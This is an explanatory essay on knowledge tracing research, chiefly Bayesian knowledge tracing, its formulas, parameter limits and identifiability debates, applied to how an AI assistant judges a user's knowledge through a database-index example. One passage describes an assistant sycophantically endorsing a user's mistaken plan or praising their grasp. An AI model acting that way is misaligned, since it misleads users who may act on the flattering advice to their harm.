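# Knowledge tracing research as a guide to how AI assistants should judge what a user knows

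## The problem of inferring what a person knows

Knowledge tracing uses a learner's right and wrong answers to estimate what they know as it changes over time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it around 1990 for computer tutoring programs, which had to decide when a student could move on to the next topic. AI assistants now face a similar problem, because how much they should explain depends on how much the user already understands.

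A user might ask an assistant why a database query takes forty seconds to pull last month's orders from a table with several million rows. The user mentions that the table has an index on the customer column, and asks whether it would help to "normalize" the table so that the newest orders come first. The user has used "index" correctly, for a lookup structure that lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table. But "normalize" is the wrong word for sorting rows. It means dividing data among tables so that each fact is stored in only one place.

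An index on the date column would probably fix the problem, because the query searches by date and the existing index covers customers, so the database reads every row. It is harder to decide how much to explain. A database administrator who typed the wrong word needs only one line. Someone who learned the word "index" from a colleague last week needs to know why the existing index doesn't help this query, and perhaps how to add another without locking the table during working hours. The user also misused the term "normalization". They may not know what it means, or they may have a sound idea under the wrong name, since keeping rows in date order can speed up a search by date. One message containing two technical terms isn't enough to tell which of these descriptions fits the user.

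Nobody can observe what the user understands about indexes, so the assistant has to infer this latent knowledge from behaviour. Knowledge tracing divides such knowledge into skills and tracks each one separately. The research literature calls a skill a "knowledge component", which Koedinger and Aleven (2026), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, define as "an acquired unit of cognitive function or structure" that one can infer from performance on related tasks. "Skill" is the plainer word, but here it has to cover more than it usually does. *Knowledge component*, an entry from LearnLab, a Carnegie Mellon research centre, includes facts, concepts and even misconceptions, as well as knowledge that a student can act on without being able to put it into words. The user who wants the newest orders first may be acting on knowledge of this last kind.

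A response is an action by the learner that relates to a skill. In a tutoring program, it is usually one step of an exercise, which the program marks right or wrong. The prior is the probability a system assigns to a person knowing the skill before it has any of the person's own responses. Each response then raises or lowers that probability.

The wider term is "user model". In *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, Kass and Finin (1989) adapted a definition by Wahlster and Kobsa, in which a user model is a store of explicit assumptions about anything in the user that may be relevant to the system's side of the dialogue. They were most interested in models kept in a separate module, where a programmer can read them. An assistant built on a language model may have no such module but may still explain indexes differently to two people. For these systems, the term therefore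 has to cover any information the system holds about the user, explicit or not.

### Where knowledge tracing came from

In 1983 John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began work on a program that taught students to write short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. The group wanted to test a theory of the mind as much as to teach. The theory holds that a cognitive skill consists largely of small rules of the form "if the goal is this, then do that". The tutor contained several hundred such rules for programming, enough to solve its own exercises step by step.

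*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) reports that students generally did well with the tutor but some floundered, so the researchers added a mechanism for deciding who needed more practice. Each section of the course introduced a handful of rules and a fixed set of exercises. The program then set remedial exercises until its estimate of the probability that the student had learned each new rule reached 0.95, a cut-off called the mastery threshold. In one introductory class, every student had the same 40 required exercises in the opening part of the course, but the number of remedial exercises ranged from 1 to 49, for totals of 41 to 89.

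Knowledge tracing is still mainly used to decide when a student should move on. Koedinger and Aleven describe tutors of this family, now common in American school mathematics, that use current estimates of what the student knows to choose each problem until the student has mastered every skill in the unit. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) mention in a footnote to *Cognitive Tutors* that public school teachers had been unwilling to let students progress at their own rate, which is the point of the method, and that teachers in Pittsburgh had only recently become willing to do so.

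The method also requires each response to be labeled with the skill it tested and whether it was correct before any estimate can be updated. The Lisp tutor produced both labels by comparing each step a student took with the steps its own rules would produce at that point. If one matched, the program accepted the step and credited the corresponding rule; if none did, it rejected the step. Free conversation doesn't come with these labels. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, applied the method to written exchanges between tutors and students, which were still lessons in which a tutor set the tasks. They first had a language model supply both labels, and most turns turned out to involve more than one skill.

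### A tutoring program and an assistant

An assistant is further off again, and in several respects at once.

| | Tutoring program | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | The program, to exercise particular skills | The user, for the user's own reasons |
| Grading | The program marks each step right or wrong | Nobody marks the user's messages |
| Observations per skill | Often seven or eight | Often one or none |
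| Why the person came | To learn | Mostly to get something done or decided, sometimes to learn |
| What a mistake costs | Needless practice, or a gap carried into the next topic | An answer the user cannot follow, does not need, or acts on to their harm |

The figure of seven or eight comes from The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, which describes tutoring software data in which students typically took that many practice exercises to learn one small component. Conversations are much too short for that. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five commercial chatbots and reports a median length of two turns. People chose to share these conversations publicly, and they are longer than those in older collections, where the median is one turn. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) excluded every answer the user didn't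 reply to and still found a mean of only five answer-and-reply pairs per conversation. Those few messages also don't all concern the same skill. The database user's single message involves indexes, normalization and how queries run, with at most one observation of each. An assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations has more evidence, but only if the same skills come up again.

How much can be inferred about a person's knowledge depends partly on who picks the task. A tutoring program that is unsure whether a student understands something can set another exercise on it, but an assistant sees only what the user raises, and people tend to ask about the things they are stuck on. A run of questions about databases may come from a beginner, or from an expert struggling with one unfamiliar part of the subject. The assistant can infer almost nothing about topics the user never mentions,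 because the user has had no occasion to show knowledge of them.

Tutors and assistants also differ in purpose. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) states that its tutors exist to change what the student knows, more than to help the student perform efficiently with what they already know. For an assistant, the priority is often reversed. About 10% of messages to ChatGPT ask for tutoring or teaching, according to ITPro's summary of OpenAI's user study, *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Nearly half ask for information to help with a decision, and another 40% ask the program to produce something or carry out a task. Newer OpenAI figures, reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), put practical advice first, at 28.1% of requests. Coding help is down to 4.6%, so the database case is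 not very typical, but it is convenient because it is unusually clear which statements are wrong. Someone whose query takes forty seconds and who has a meeting at ten does not want an exercise on indexes. Some users do want to understand, however, and their requests often read the same.

An assistant's mistakes are also harder to catch than a tutoring program's. If a tutoring program credits a student with a skill too early, the student starts getting things wrong in the next section, and a teacher may notice. If it is too cautious, the student does a few extra exercises. A user who gets an answer pitched at the wrong level may close the window, and the assistant gets no sign that anything went wrong. Or the user may follow the advice. Someone who takes the misused word seriously could spend a day splitting up the orders table and end up with a slow query and a more complicated database.

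### Expertise as a profile

Some early systems reduced all this to one estimate of how expert the user was. Kass and Finin mention programs whose entire user model was a single number, and others sorted users into types.

Knowledge tracing starts from the assumption that a person can know one part of a skill without knowing the rest. The Lisp tutor showed students its model of what they knew in a window called the skill meter, which had a bar for each rule, shaded according to the probability that the student knew it, and a check mark beside each rule the student had mastered. Lisp has three basic functions for building lists, and the tutor tracked each one separately with simple lists, with lists inside lists, and inside the definition of a new function. It therefore made nine estimates for what a textbook would treat as three things to learn. Students found these functions hard, so Corbett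 and Anderson did not want to assume that someone who could use one with simple lists could also use it in the other two settings. They were less strict with a group of easier functions, using a single rule for all of them to cover the step from simple lists to nested ones.

So designers choose how much each skill covers, and they can choose badly. When Anderson and colleagues wrote, it was controversial in education whether a complex ability could be divided into separate skills at all. For the subjects their tutors taught, they answered with "a resounding yes". Nobody has drawn up a comparable list of skills for everything people ask an assistant about, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

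A profile is still useful without the complete list. On a single scale, the database user's correct "index" and mistaken "normalize" average out to something like "intermediate", a label that fits many people who need different answers. One is a web developer who writes queries every day but has never looked at how the database runs them. Another managed databases for twenty years and knows exactly how they store rows on disk, but has forgotten half the syntax. The developer could write the command unaided but needs to know the reason for it, while the former administrator just needs the command and would find the reason tedious. An assistant that knows only that both users are "intermediate" will give them the same medium-length explanation, which suits neither.

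A person's general level in a subject is still of some use, because skills tend to go together. Someone who can read a query plan (a description of how a database will run a query) very likely knows what an index is. When there is no evidence about a particular skill, the person's apparent level in the subject is a reasonable basis for the prior. It is a mistake to keep relying on that level once the person has shown something more specific.

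### Three separate questions

An assistant could not decide what to write from even a perfect profile of the user's knowledge alone. What the user knows, whether a given statement by the user is true, and what reply would serve the user are separate questions that require different evidence.

The database case shows that the first two are separate. The assistant can be sure that normalizing a table does not put its newest rows first while having very little idea how much the user knows. Experts say false things because they are hasty or their knowledge is out of date, and beginners repeat true things that they do not understand. A false statement is some evidence of a gap, and a person's known expertise is some evidence that what they say is right, but neither is conclusive. If the user turned out to be a senior database engineer, the assistant would have good reason to suspect a slip of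 the tongue, but no reason to think that normalization sorts rows.

Kass and Finin give an example of how the most useful reply depends on a person's goal. A student asks an adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester, and the answer is no. If the student wants that course with that teacher, a helpful adviser would add that Smith will teach it next year. If any teacher will do, the adviser would add that Professor Jones is teaching it next semester, and if the student mainly wants to study with Smith, the adviser would name the course Smith is teaching instead. The facts and what the student knows are the same in all three cases. Similarly, two users who know equally little about database indexes may need quite different replies if one has to keep the database running for years and the other will never open it again after today.

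Keeping the questions separate also helps to identify two faults in an assistant's judgment. Stereotyping is treating a person according to an assumed group instead of evidence about that person. It distorts the estimate of what the user knows, as when an assistant explains indexes from scratch because the user's name or phrasing suggests a beginner, even though the user's message uses the word correctly. Sycophancy is shifting an answer or an assessment towards what the user seems to want, beyond what the evidence supports. It can distort the assistant's judgment about databases, as when it endorses the plan to normalize the orders table because the user sounds attached to it. It can also distort the estimate of the user's knowledge, as when the assistant praises the user's grasp of the subject for the same reason.

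## How Bayesian knowledge tracing updates a belief about one skill

The shaded bars in the Lisp tutor's skill meter came from a model that uses only four fixed numbers per skill. Corbett and Anderson adapted it from earlier work by the psychologist Richard Atkinson. It later became known as Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Researchers have since proposed many extensions and rivals, but tutoring systems still use BKT in production, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026).

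In BKT, a student either knows a skill or does not. Answers are imperfect evidence of which is true, because a student without the skill may guess right and a student with it may slip. Two of the four numbers are the probabilities of guessing and slipping, and the other two describe how students come to have the skill.

| Symbol | Name | The probability that... | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(L0) | Prior | a student knows the skill before the first exercise on it | 0.36 |
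| P(T) | Learning rate | a student who lacks the skill learns it from one exercise | 0.10 |
| P(G) | Guess | a student who lacks the skill answers right | 0.30 |
| P(S) | Slip | a student who has the skill answers wrong | 0.05 |

The example values come from an illustration in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013). They would suit a program that teaches databases. Each exercise shows a slow query and asks which of three or four columns to index, so a student with no idea picks the right one about 30% of the time.

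Designers usually estimate the four values from earlier students' records, choosing the numbers that best predict those students' answers. The Lisp tutor at first used the same four values for every rule, and its predictions correlated at only 0.47 with students' actual accuracy across 158 steps. When Corbett and Anderson fitted separate values for each rule to the same data, the correlation rose to 0.85, though some of that gain was bound to come from having more numbers to adjust.

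The fitting can work with little data. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, cites a simulation study in which 25 students with three exercises each were enough to place the moment of mastery within two or three exercises, provided the learning rate was low. Interpreting the parameter values took 250 students with six exercises each, and quite different values can sometimes fit the same answers. Most software returns a single best value for each of the four parameters. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a package that instead returns a range of plausible values and carries that uncertainty into the estimate of what a student knows.

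### From one answer to the next

Let p be the current probability that the student knows the skill, and write T, G and S for the learning rate, guess and slip. After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives:

p after a right answer = p(1 − S) / (p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G)

The top line is the chance that the student knows the skill and doesn't slip. The bottom line adds the other route to a right answer, which is to lack the skill and guess. The same reasoning for a wrong answer gives:

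p after a wrong answer = pS / (pS + (1 − p)(1 − G))

The student may also have learned something from doing the exercise. The program therefore adds a share T of whatever doubt remains:

new p = p after the answer + (1 − p after the answer) × T

Corbett and colleagues point out that T is the same whether the answer was right or wrong, an assumption they took over from Atkinson. The new p then yields a prediction for the next exercise:

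chance of a right answer = p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G

A new student in the database course starts at 0.36. If the first answer is right, the first formula gives 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.192), or 0.64, and the learning step lifts this to 0.68. If the first answer is wrong, the second formula gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.448), or 0.04, and the learning step lifts that to 0.13. Here is a student who gets the first exercise right, the second wrong and the next three right:

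| Exercise | p before | Predicted chance of a right answer | Answer | p after the answer | p after the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.534 | Right | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 0.740 | Wrong | 0.130 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.441 | Right | 0.467 | 0.521 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.638 | Right | 0.775 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.818 | Right | 0.926 | 0.933 |

Three right answers in a row would have raised the estimate to 0.96, but because of the mistake in the second exercise, it is only 0.93 after five exercises.

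The order of the answers also matters. A right answer followed by a wrong one leaves the estimate at 0.22, while a wrong answer followed by a right one leaves it at 0.40. Without the learning step, the two estimates would be equal. The second is higher because the student may have just learned the skill, whereas learning can't explain a right answer followed by a wrong one.

*KT Learning Lab 1* explains that, by the usual convention, only the first attempt at each exercise counts as an answer, and a request for help counts as a wrong answer.

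### How much one answer counts

The formulas are simpler when written with odds, the probability that the student knows the skill divided by the probability that the student does not. A probability of 0.36 gives odds of 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. A right answer multiplies the odds by (1 − S)/G, and a wrong answer multiplies them by S/(1 − G).

Students who know the skill answer correctly 95% of the time, and those who don't know it answer correctly 30% of the time. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds that a student knows the skill by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.70, which is the same as dividing by about 14. Two right answers multiply the odds by only about 10, so they don't quite make up for one wrong answer.

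These weights depend on the question as much as on the student. Suppose the program asks "Would an index on the date column help this query?" A student without the skill now has an even chance of guessing correctly, so the weight of a right answer falls from 3.2 to 1.9. Before the learning step, a right answer then raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.52 instead of 0.64. If the wording gives the answer away, so that nine in ten students without the skill get it right, the weight is 1.06 and a right answer is hardly evidence, raising the estimate only from 0.36 to 0.37.

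Slips weaken the evidence from wrong answers in the same way. The worked example in *KT Learning Lab 1* has a slip rate of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.2, so a wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.375 and lowers an estimate of 0.40 to 0.20. With a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.3, the same mistake would lower it to 0.05.

Many models use the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, because multiplying odds is the same as adding logits. On that scale, a right answer in the database course adds 1.15 and a wrong one subtracts 2.64. The learning step turns odds of o into (o + T)/(1 − T), which isn't a simple addition on the logit scale and raises low odds proportionally much more than high ones.

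### Where the estimate settles, and limits on the values

Van de Sande worked out where the estimate goes if the answers keep coming out the same way. With nothing but right answers it climbs towards 1. With nothing but wrong answers it doesn't fall to 0, because the learning step keeps adding to it. It settles at the point where the loss from a wrong answer and the gain from the learning step cancel out:

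floor = (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S)

A value at which the estimate stops changing is called a fixed point. In the database course, the floor is 0.07/0.65, or about 0.11. The estimate for a new student reaches this floor, to two decimal places, after two wrong answers, and further wrong answers barely change it.

As a result, if a student fails twenty exercises in a row and then gets one right, the estimate is 0.35, almost exactly where it starts for a newcomer. The effect of right answers lasts longer. After ten in a row, it takes five consecutive mistakes to bring the estimate below one half.

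The estimate behaves sensibly only if the values respect two limits that van de Sande derives:

G + S < 1

T < 1 − S/(1 − G)

When G and S add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimated probability that the student has the skill, and a wrong answer raises it. With a guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.5, for example, students who lack the skill answer correctly more often than students who have it. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the student has the skill by 0.83, and a wrong one multiplies them by 1.25. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) describe the values in such a model as violating its conceptual meaning, a fault now also known as semantic degeneracy.

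A wrong answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by S/(1 − G), and the learning step then multiplies them by at least 1/(1 − T). If T is so large that the product of these factors is greater than 1, every wrong answer raises the estimate. With a guess rate of 0.4 and a slip rate of 0.3, the limit on T is 0.5. If T is 0.6, a wrong answer raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.73. More wrong answers push it towards 1, and the program eventually certifies that a student who has answered every question wrong has mastered the skill.

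If the learning rate T is exactly 1, a single exercise makes the model certain that the student knows the skill, whatever the student answers. Real data can produce rates at or near this limit. Corbett and Anderson's fitted rates for two easy groups of Lisp rules were 1.00, to two decimal places, among students who later did well on the test. The formulas still return probabilities between 0 and 1, so the output doesn't reveal the problem.

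Many designers impose stricter caps on guess and slip. *KT Learning Lab 1* reports that Corbett and Anderson kept guess below 0.3 and slip below 0.1, while Baker and colleagues require each to be below 0.5, arguing that beyond this point behaviour no longer means what it appears to mean. Joseph Beck requires only that the two add up to less than 1. Beck supports this looser rule with the example of software that listens to students speak, where speech recognition errors can push either rate above 0.5 without making the model absurd.

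In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro add a rule that the prior must lie above the floor, because otherwise a wrong first answer raises the estimate. The parameter values in *BEAGLE* (2026), a simulated student that learns to program, break this rule but satisfy both of van de Sande's. The prior is 0.10 and the floor is 0.27, so a wrong first answer raises the estimate to 0.26. This is strange to anyone who expects a wrong answer to lower the estimate, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If a quarter of students really do learn the skill from one exercise, a student who has just failed one is more likely to know the skill now than before trying it.

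### The mastery threshold

The Lisp tutor stopped setting exercises on a rule when p reached its mastery threshold of 0.95, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. In the database course, the student in the table needs one more right answer to reach this threshold. That answer would raise the estimate to 0.98.

The threshold applies to the probability that the student knows the skill, which differs from the probability of a right answer. When the first is exactly 0.95, the second is 92% in the database course, because students who know the skill still slip. The four values don't determine whether 0.95 is the right place to stop. That depends on how much harm comes from stopping too early or too late.

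Corbett and colleagues report a test of the whole procedure. Twenty-five students worked through five sections of the Lisp course, practising in each until every rule reached the threshold, and 56% of them then scored at least 90% on the tests. In a second group of 21 students who did only the required exercises, 24% scored that high. This is good evidence that practising up to the threshold helps, but weaker evidence that the model's estimates are a good way to choose the practice, because the first group did an average of 29 exercises beyond the 38 that both groups completed. A better comparison would have been a group that did the same amount of extra practice, assigned without using the estimates.

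Because schools could not wait for every student to master every skill, the mathematics tutors from the same laboratory capped the number of problems in each section and moved students on when they reached the cap. At the group's main high school site in Pittsburgh, on average, only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section.

### What the model assumes, and how later versions relax it

BKT treats a skill as either known or unknown. An estimate of 0.5 means an even chance that the student knows the skill, and the model cannot represent a student who half understands indexes. The Lisp students' test results suggest that this simplification matters. They scored 88%, 81% and 81% on three tests where the model predicted 94%, 89% and 86%. Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students had learned rules that were good enough for the tutor's exercises but not for the test, such as rules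 that relied on features of the tutor's screen. The weaker a student's factual knowledge of Lisp, the more the model overestimated the test score. Some later versions add intermediate states or give credit for partly correct answers.

Standard BKT also has no forgetting, so it cannot represent a former database administrator who has forgotten half the commands. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) write in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that once the model infers that a student has learned a skill, even a long run of failures cannot reverse that inference. This is strictly true only if the estimated probability that the student knows the skill has reached exactly 1. Below 1, failures do lower the estimate, but only by making it more likely that the student never had the skill and guessed the earlier right answers.

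The usual remedy is a fifth value, F, the probability of losing the skill between one exercise and the next. Pradhan and colleagues give the revised learning step:

new p = p after the answer × (1 − F) + (1 − p after the answer) × T

A forgetting rate, F, lets the estimate follow recent answers more closely, which may be useful even when nobody has forgotten anything. Khajah and colleagues note that a distracted student is likely to do badly on several exercises in a row, whereas standard BKT treats each slip as independent of the last. But F also limits how high the estimate can go. In the database course, a forgetting rate of 0.05 would hold it at 0.93 or below, so a program that kept its threshold at 0.95 would never let anyone finish. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes one version with separate forgetting rates for the same day and a new day, and another in which knowledge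 decays exponentially over time.

Bayesian knowledge tracing uses a separate copy of the model for each skill, and the copies share no information. If a student does well on query plans, the estimate of how well they know indexes doesn't change. Khajah and colleagues measured how much information this loses, using records from the online mathematics tutor ASSISTments. They found a correlation of 0.39 between students' accuracy on the skills they had already practised and their accuracy on the next one. Their extended version of the model adds an estimate of each student's general ability. It can also merge skills that students seem to learn together, so that practice on one counts towards the other.

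The basic model assumes that all exercises within a skill are equally hard. Pradhan and colleagues list a version that gives each exercise its own guess and slip rates, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more than a right answer to an easy one. Baker and colleagues let the two rates vary with the circumstances of each answer. They trained their version using students' later answers, since a right answer followed by two more right answers probably wasn't a guess. Once trained, the model estimates guesses and slips without those later answers, from clues such as how fast the student responded. In later tests, it improved predictions on some datasets and made them worse on others.

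The learning rate, T, is just as uniform. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018) object in *Learning meets Assessment* that BKT does not represent teaching, so T is the same whether the student has just read an excellent explanation or none. T also stays the same from the first exercise to the fiftieth. The remaining gap in average performance should therefore shrink by a constant fraction at each step, but van de Sande cites a study of physics students whose progress followed a power law instead, even when the researchers looked at individual students.

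T and the other three values are also the same for every student. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994) explain in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* that the tutor therefore misjudges students, giving fast learners more practice than they need and slow learners less. One student's answers are too few to fit four values for every rule, so the researchers gave each student four weights, one for each kind of value. The tutor converts a value to odds, multiplies by the student's weight and converts back, so a weight of 2 turns a learning rate of 0.10 into 0.18. It sets the weights from the number of mistakes the student has made in the required exercises so far.

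Individual rates would also change the estimate for the student who failed twenty exercises and then got one right. If those failures had lowered that student's learning rate from 0.10 to 0.01, the estimate after the right answer would be 0.04 instead of 0.35, and the program would treat the answer as a probable guess.

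## When the same answers fit different states of knowledge

The estimate depends heavily on the four values, so it matters whether earlier students' records can determine them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given enough data, only one set of values fits. Researchers argued for about ten years over whether Bayesian knowledge tracing is identifiable.

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that the same answers can fit different states of knowledge. They compared three sets of parameter values for one skill, all with a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. The middle set comes from the database course.

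| | Guess rate 0 | Guess rate 0.30 | Guess rate 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the skill at the start | 56% | 36% | 1% |
| Answer exercise 1 right | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Answer exercise 5 right | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Answer exercise 10 right | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Know the skill before exercise 5 | 71% | 58% | 35% |
| Know the skill before exercise 10 | 83% | 75% | 62% |

A teacher who saw only the percentage of right answers at each exercise could not tell which set of values described the class. The choice still affects how much practice a program gives before it treats a skill as mastered. Beck and Chang count 24 practice opportunities with the first set and 32 with the third. A cap on guessing doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the first two sets both fall within the limit of 0.3 used in the Carnegie Mellon tutors.

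### Adding outside knowledge to the fit

Beck and Chang concluded that performance data alone could never settle the values, however much of it one collected. Their remedy was to build in some knowledge of which values are plausible. They gave each of the four values a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over the numbers that value might take. (It is a different thing from the prior P(L0), which is one of the four values.)

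A Dirichlet prior works like a record of imaginary earlier students. For P(L0), Beck and Chang imagined nine students who knew the skill and six who didn't, which gives an average of 0.6. The software adds real observations to the imaginary ones, so the estimate for a skill with few records stays close to that average, while the estimate for a skill with many records can move further away. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. Imagining ninety students who knew the skill and sixty who didn't would have given the same average but a much stronger pull.

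Beck and Chang tested Dirichlet priors on data from a program that listens to children read aloud, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. They fitted the model to about half of the data, which came from 360 children mostly aged six to eight, and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.620 with Dirichlet priors and 0.614 without them.

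That gain is tiny, and the stronger case for the priors is that they produced more believable values. For three words picked at random from different parts of the data, the model with priors predicted that children would need between 15 and 24 exposures to master each word. The model without them predicted 302 for "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". Some of this improvement comes directly from the prior on the learning rate, which makes rates near zero very unlikely. Word frequency provides a more independent check, because Beck and Chang had not used it to set the priors. Children should already know common words better than rare ones, and frequency explained 16% of the variation in P(L0) with the priors but only 1% without them.

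### Why the average curve is ambiguous

Van de Sande later worked out where the three matching curves come from. At each exercise, a share T of the students who still lack the skill learn it. After n exercises, then:

share of students who lack the skill = (1 − P(L0)) × (1 − T)^n

Students with the skill answer correctly at a rate of 1 − S and students without it at a rate of G. If everyone had the skill, the average would be 1 − S, and each student who lacks it lowers the total by 1 − S − G. The average is therefore:

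share of right answers = 1 − S − A(1 − T)^n, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − P(L0))

The four values have become three quantities. S sets the level that the curve approaches, T sets how fast it gets there, and A sets how far below that level it starts. The guess rate and the prior appear only inside A, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. With a slip rate of 0.05:

- 56% knew it and nobody guesses: A = 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.418
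- 36% knew it and 30% guess: A = 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.416

The difference of 0.002 comes from rounding and would disappear with a prior of 0.562 in the first case. Every prior from 0 to 0.562 has a guess rate that gives exactly the same curve. For Beck and Chang's first and third sets, the formula gives mastery at 21 and 29 exercises. They report slightly higher figures, 24 and 32, but the two sets still differ by eight exercises.

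Van de Sande's derivation shows that the ambiguity comes from averaging over students. Some researchers fit the model by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual answers, and with many students this amounts to fitting the average curve. Van de Sande recommends maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the parameter values that make the students' actual sequences of answers most probable.

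### What each student's sequence adds

Two exercises are enough to show what the average leaves out. The update formulas give these predictions for the second exercise under the same three sets of values:

| Right on exercise 2 | Guess rate 0 | Guess rate 0.30 | Guess rate 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Students who got exercise 1 right | 95% | 74% | 58% |
| Students who got exercise 1 wrong | 15% | 39% | 57% |

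If nobody guesses, a right answer proves that the student has the skill, and the student can get the next question wrong only by slipping. If nearly all the early right answers are guesses, the first answer is almost no help in predicting the second. Anyone who recorded which student gave which answer could therefore easily tell the three cases apart.

This is why Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, said that the problem Beck and Chang had found was not one of identifiability. BKT is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes from step to step and produces noisy signals. Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing theorem about such models to prove that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its values. Some conditions are necessary because if every student knew the skill from the start, nobody would need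 to guess, and no amount of data could reveal the guess rate.

Van de Sande had already argued that the ambiguity disappears when the model follows individual answers. Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning environment*, thought this too optimistic for real data. They used seven data sets from a physics game in which groups of students set the height of a ramp so that a car would land on a target. For each data set, they restarted the fit from random values until they had at least 200 good fits, then measured how much the parameter values varied. The slip rate was well determined in every data set, with a standard deviation of at most 0.10, but the standard deviation reached 0.36 for the prior and 0.28 for the guess rate.

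In what Gweon and colleagues consider their clearest case, the correlation between the prior and the guess rate was −0.79, so fits with more initial knowledge had less guessing, as A predicts. But the learning rate in that data set was 1.00. If everyone has the skill after one exercise, only the first answer depends on the prior or the guess rate, and a single average can't determine both. Any proof of identifiability has to exclude exceptional cases like this one. The same trade-off appeared in noisier data sets with lower learning rates, where the more likely cause is too little data.

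### Semantic degeneracy

Beck and Chang fitted their models with expectation-maximization, which works from each child's sequence of answers, so averaging cannot explain the 5,306 exposures that children supposedly needed to learn "Rome". Scarce data may be part of the explanation, since "twist", which had the fewest records of the three words, had the most absurd result. Shchepakin and colleagues also blame the fitting method, which can settle on values that are better than any nearby but not the best overall.

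Doroudi and Brunskill drew attention to semantic degeneracy as a separate problem, which more data and better software would not fix. Even when only one set of parameter values fits the answers, those values can contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean, even when guess and slip add up to 1 or less. This can happen because students don't learn in the way the model assumes.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, give an example with simulated students who learn gradually. In their simulation, the logit of the chance of a right answer starts at a level that depends on the student and rises by a fixed amount with each exercise:

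chance of a right answer on exercise i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γi)))

Here θ is the student's ability, which averages −2, and γ is the learning rate, which is 0.05 for slow learners and 0.10 for fast ones. A student of average ability begins with about a 12% chance of answering correctly. After 20 exercises, the chance is about 27% for a slow learner and 50% for a fast one. Nobody in this simulation switches suddenly from not knowing to knowing. Doroudi and Brunskill then fitted BKT, which assumes exactly such a switch, to three groups of 200 of these students:

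| Fitted value | Slow learners | Fast learners | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Learning rate | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Guess | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Slip | 0.448 | 0.435 | 0.410 |

These students improved gradually and had no state of mastery to slip from, so the last row does not mean that students who have mastered the skill still get more than four in ten exercises wrong. BKT can represent only two levels of performance, G and 1 − S, and its best fit to the gradual improvement put the upper level at 55% to 59% right answers. A program that used these values with the usual threshold of 0.95 would declare mastery when students had a 45% to 60% chance of getting the next exercise right, with slow learners at the lower end.

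Most of the usual checks would not catch this. In all three fits, guess and slip add up to less than 0.6, and each is below 0.5, the limit that Pradhan and colleagues build into their software to prevent degenerate values. The fits for slow learners and for the mixed group also satisfy the rule from Shchepakin and colleagues that the prior must lie above the floor. Corbett and Anderson's stricter cap of 0.1 on slips would have ruled out all three, but the model would still have assumed sudden learning when the learning was gradual, and this mismatch would have distorted the other values instead. Adding more students would only make the estimate of the misleading slip rate more precise.

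### A "forgetting rate" that mostly reflected difficulty

The most detailed recent study of the problem concerns a different model. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Arman Kostanian and Armen Beklaryan treat knowledge of a topic as a quantity k between 0 and 1 that grows with practice and decays without it:

rate of change of k = a(1 − k) − Λk

Λ is the forgetting rate, and a is the effect of practice, including practice on related topics. Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, for two topics, the right practice schedule determines every value in the model. The schedule must include a period of rest and a period of practice on each topic alone, at more than one intensity. During rest, a is zero and k decays exponentially, so two readings of k give the forgetting rate. Practising one topic at two intensities then shows how strongly it responds to practice, and the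 change in the other topic over the same period shows how much of the learning transfers.

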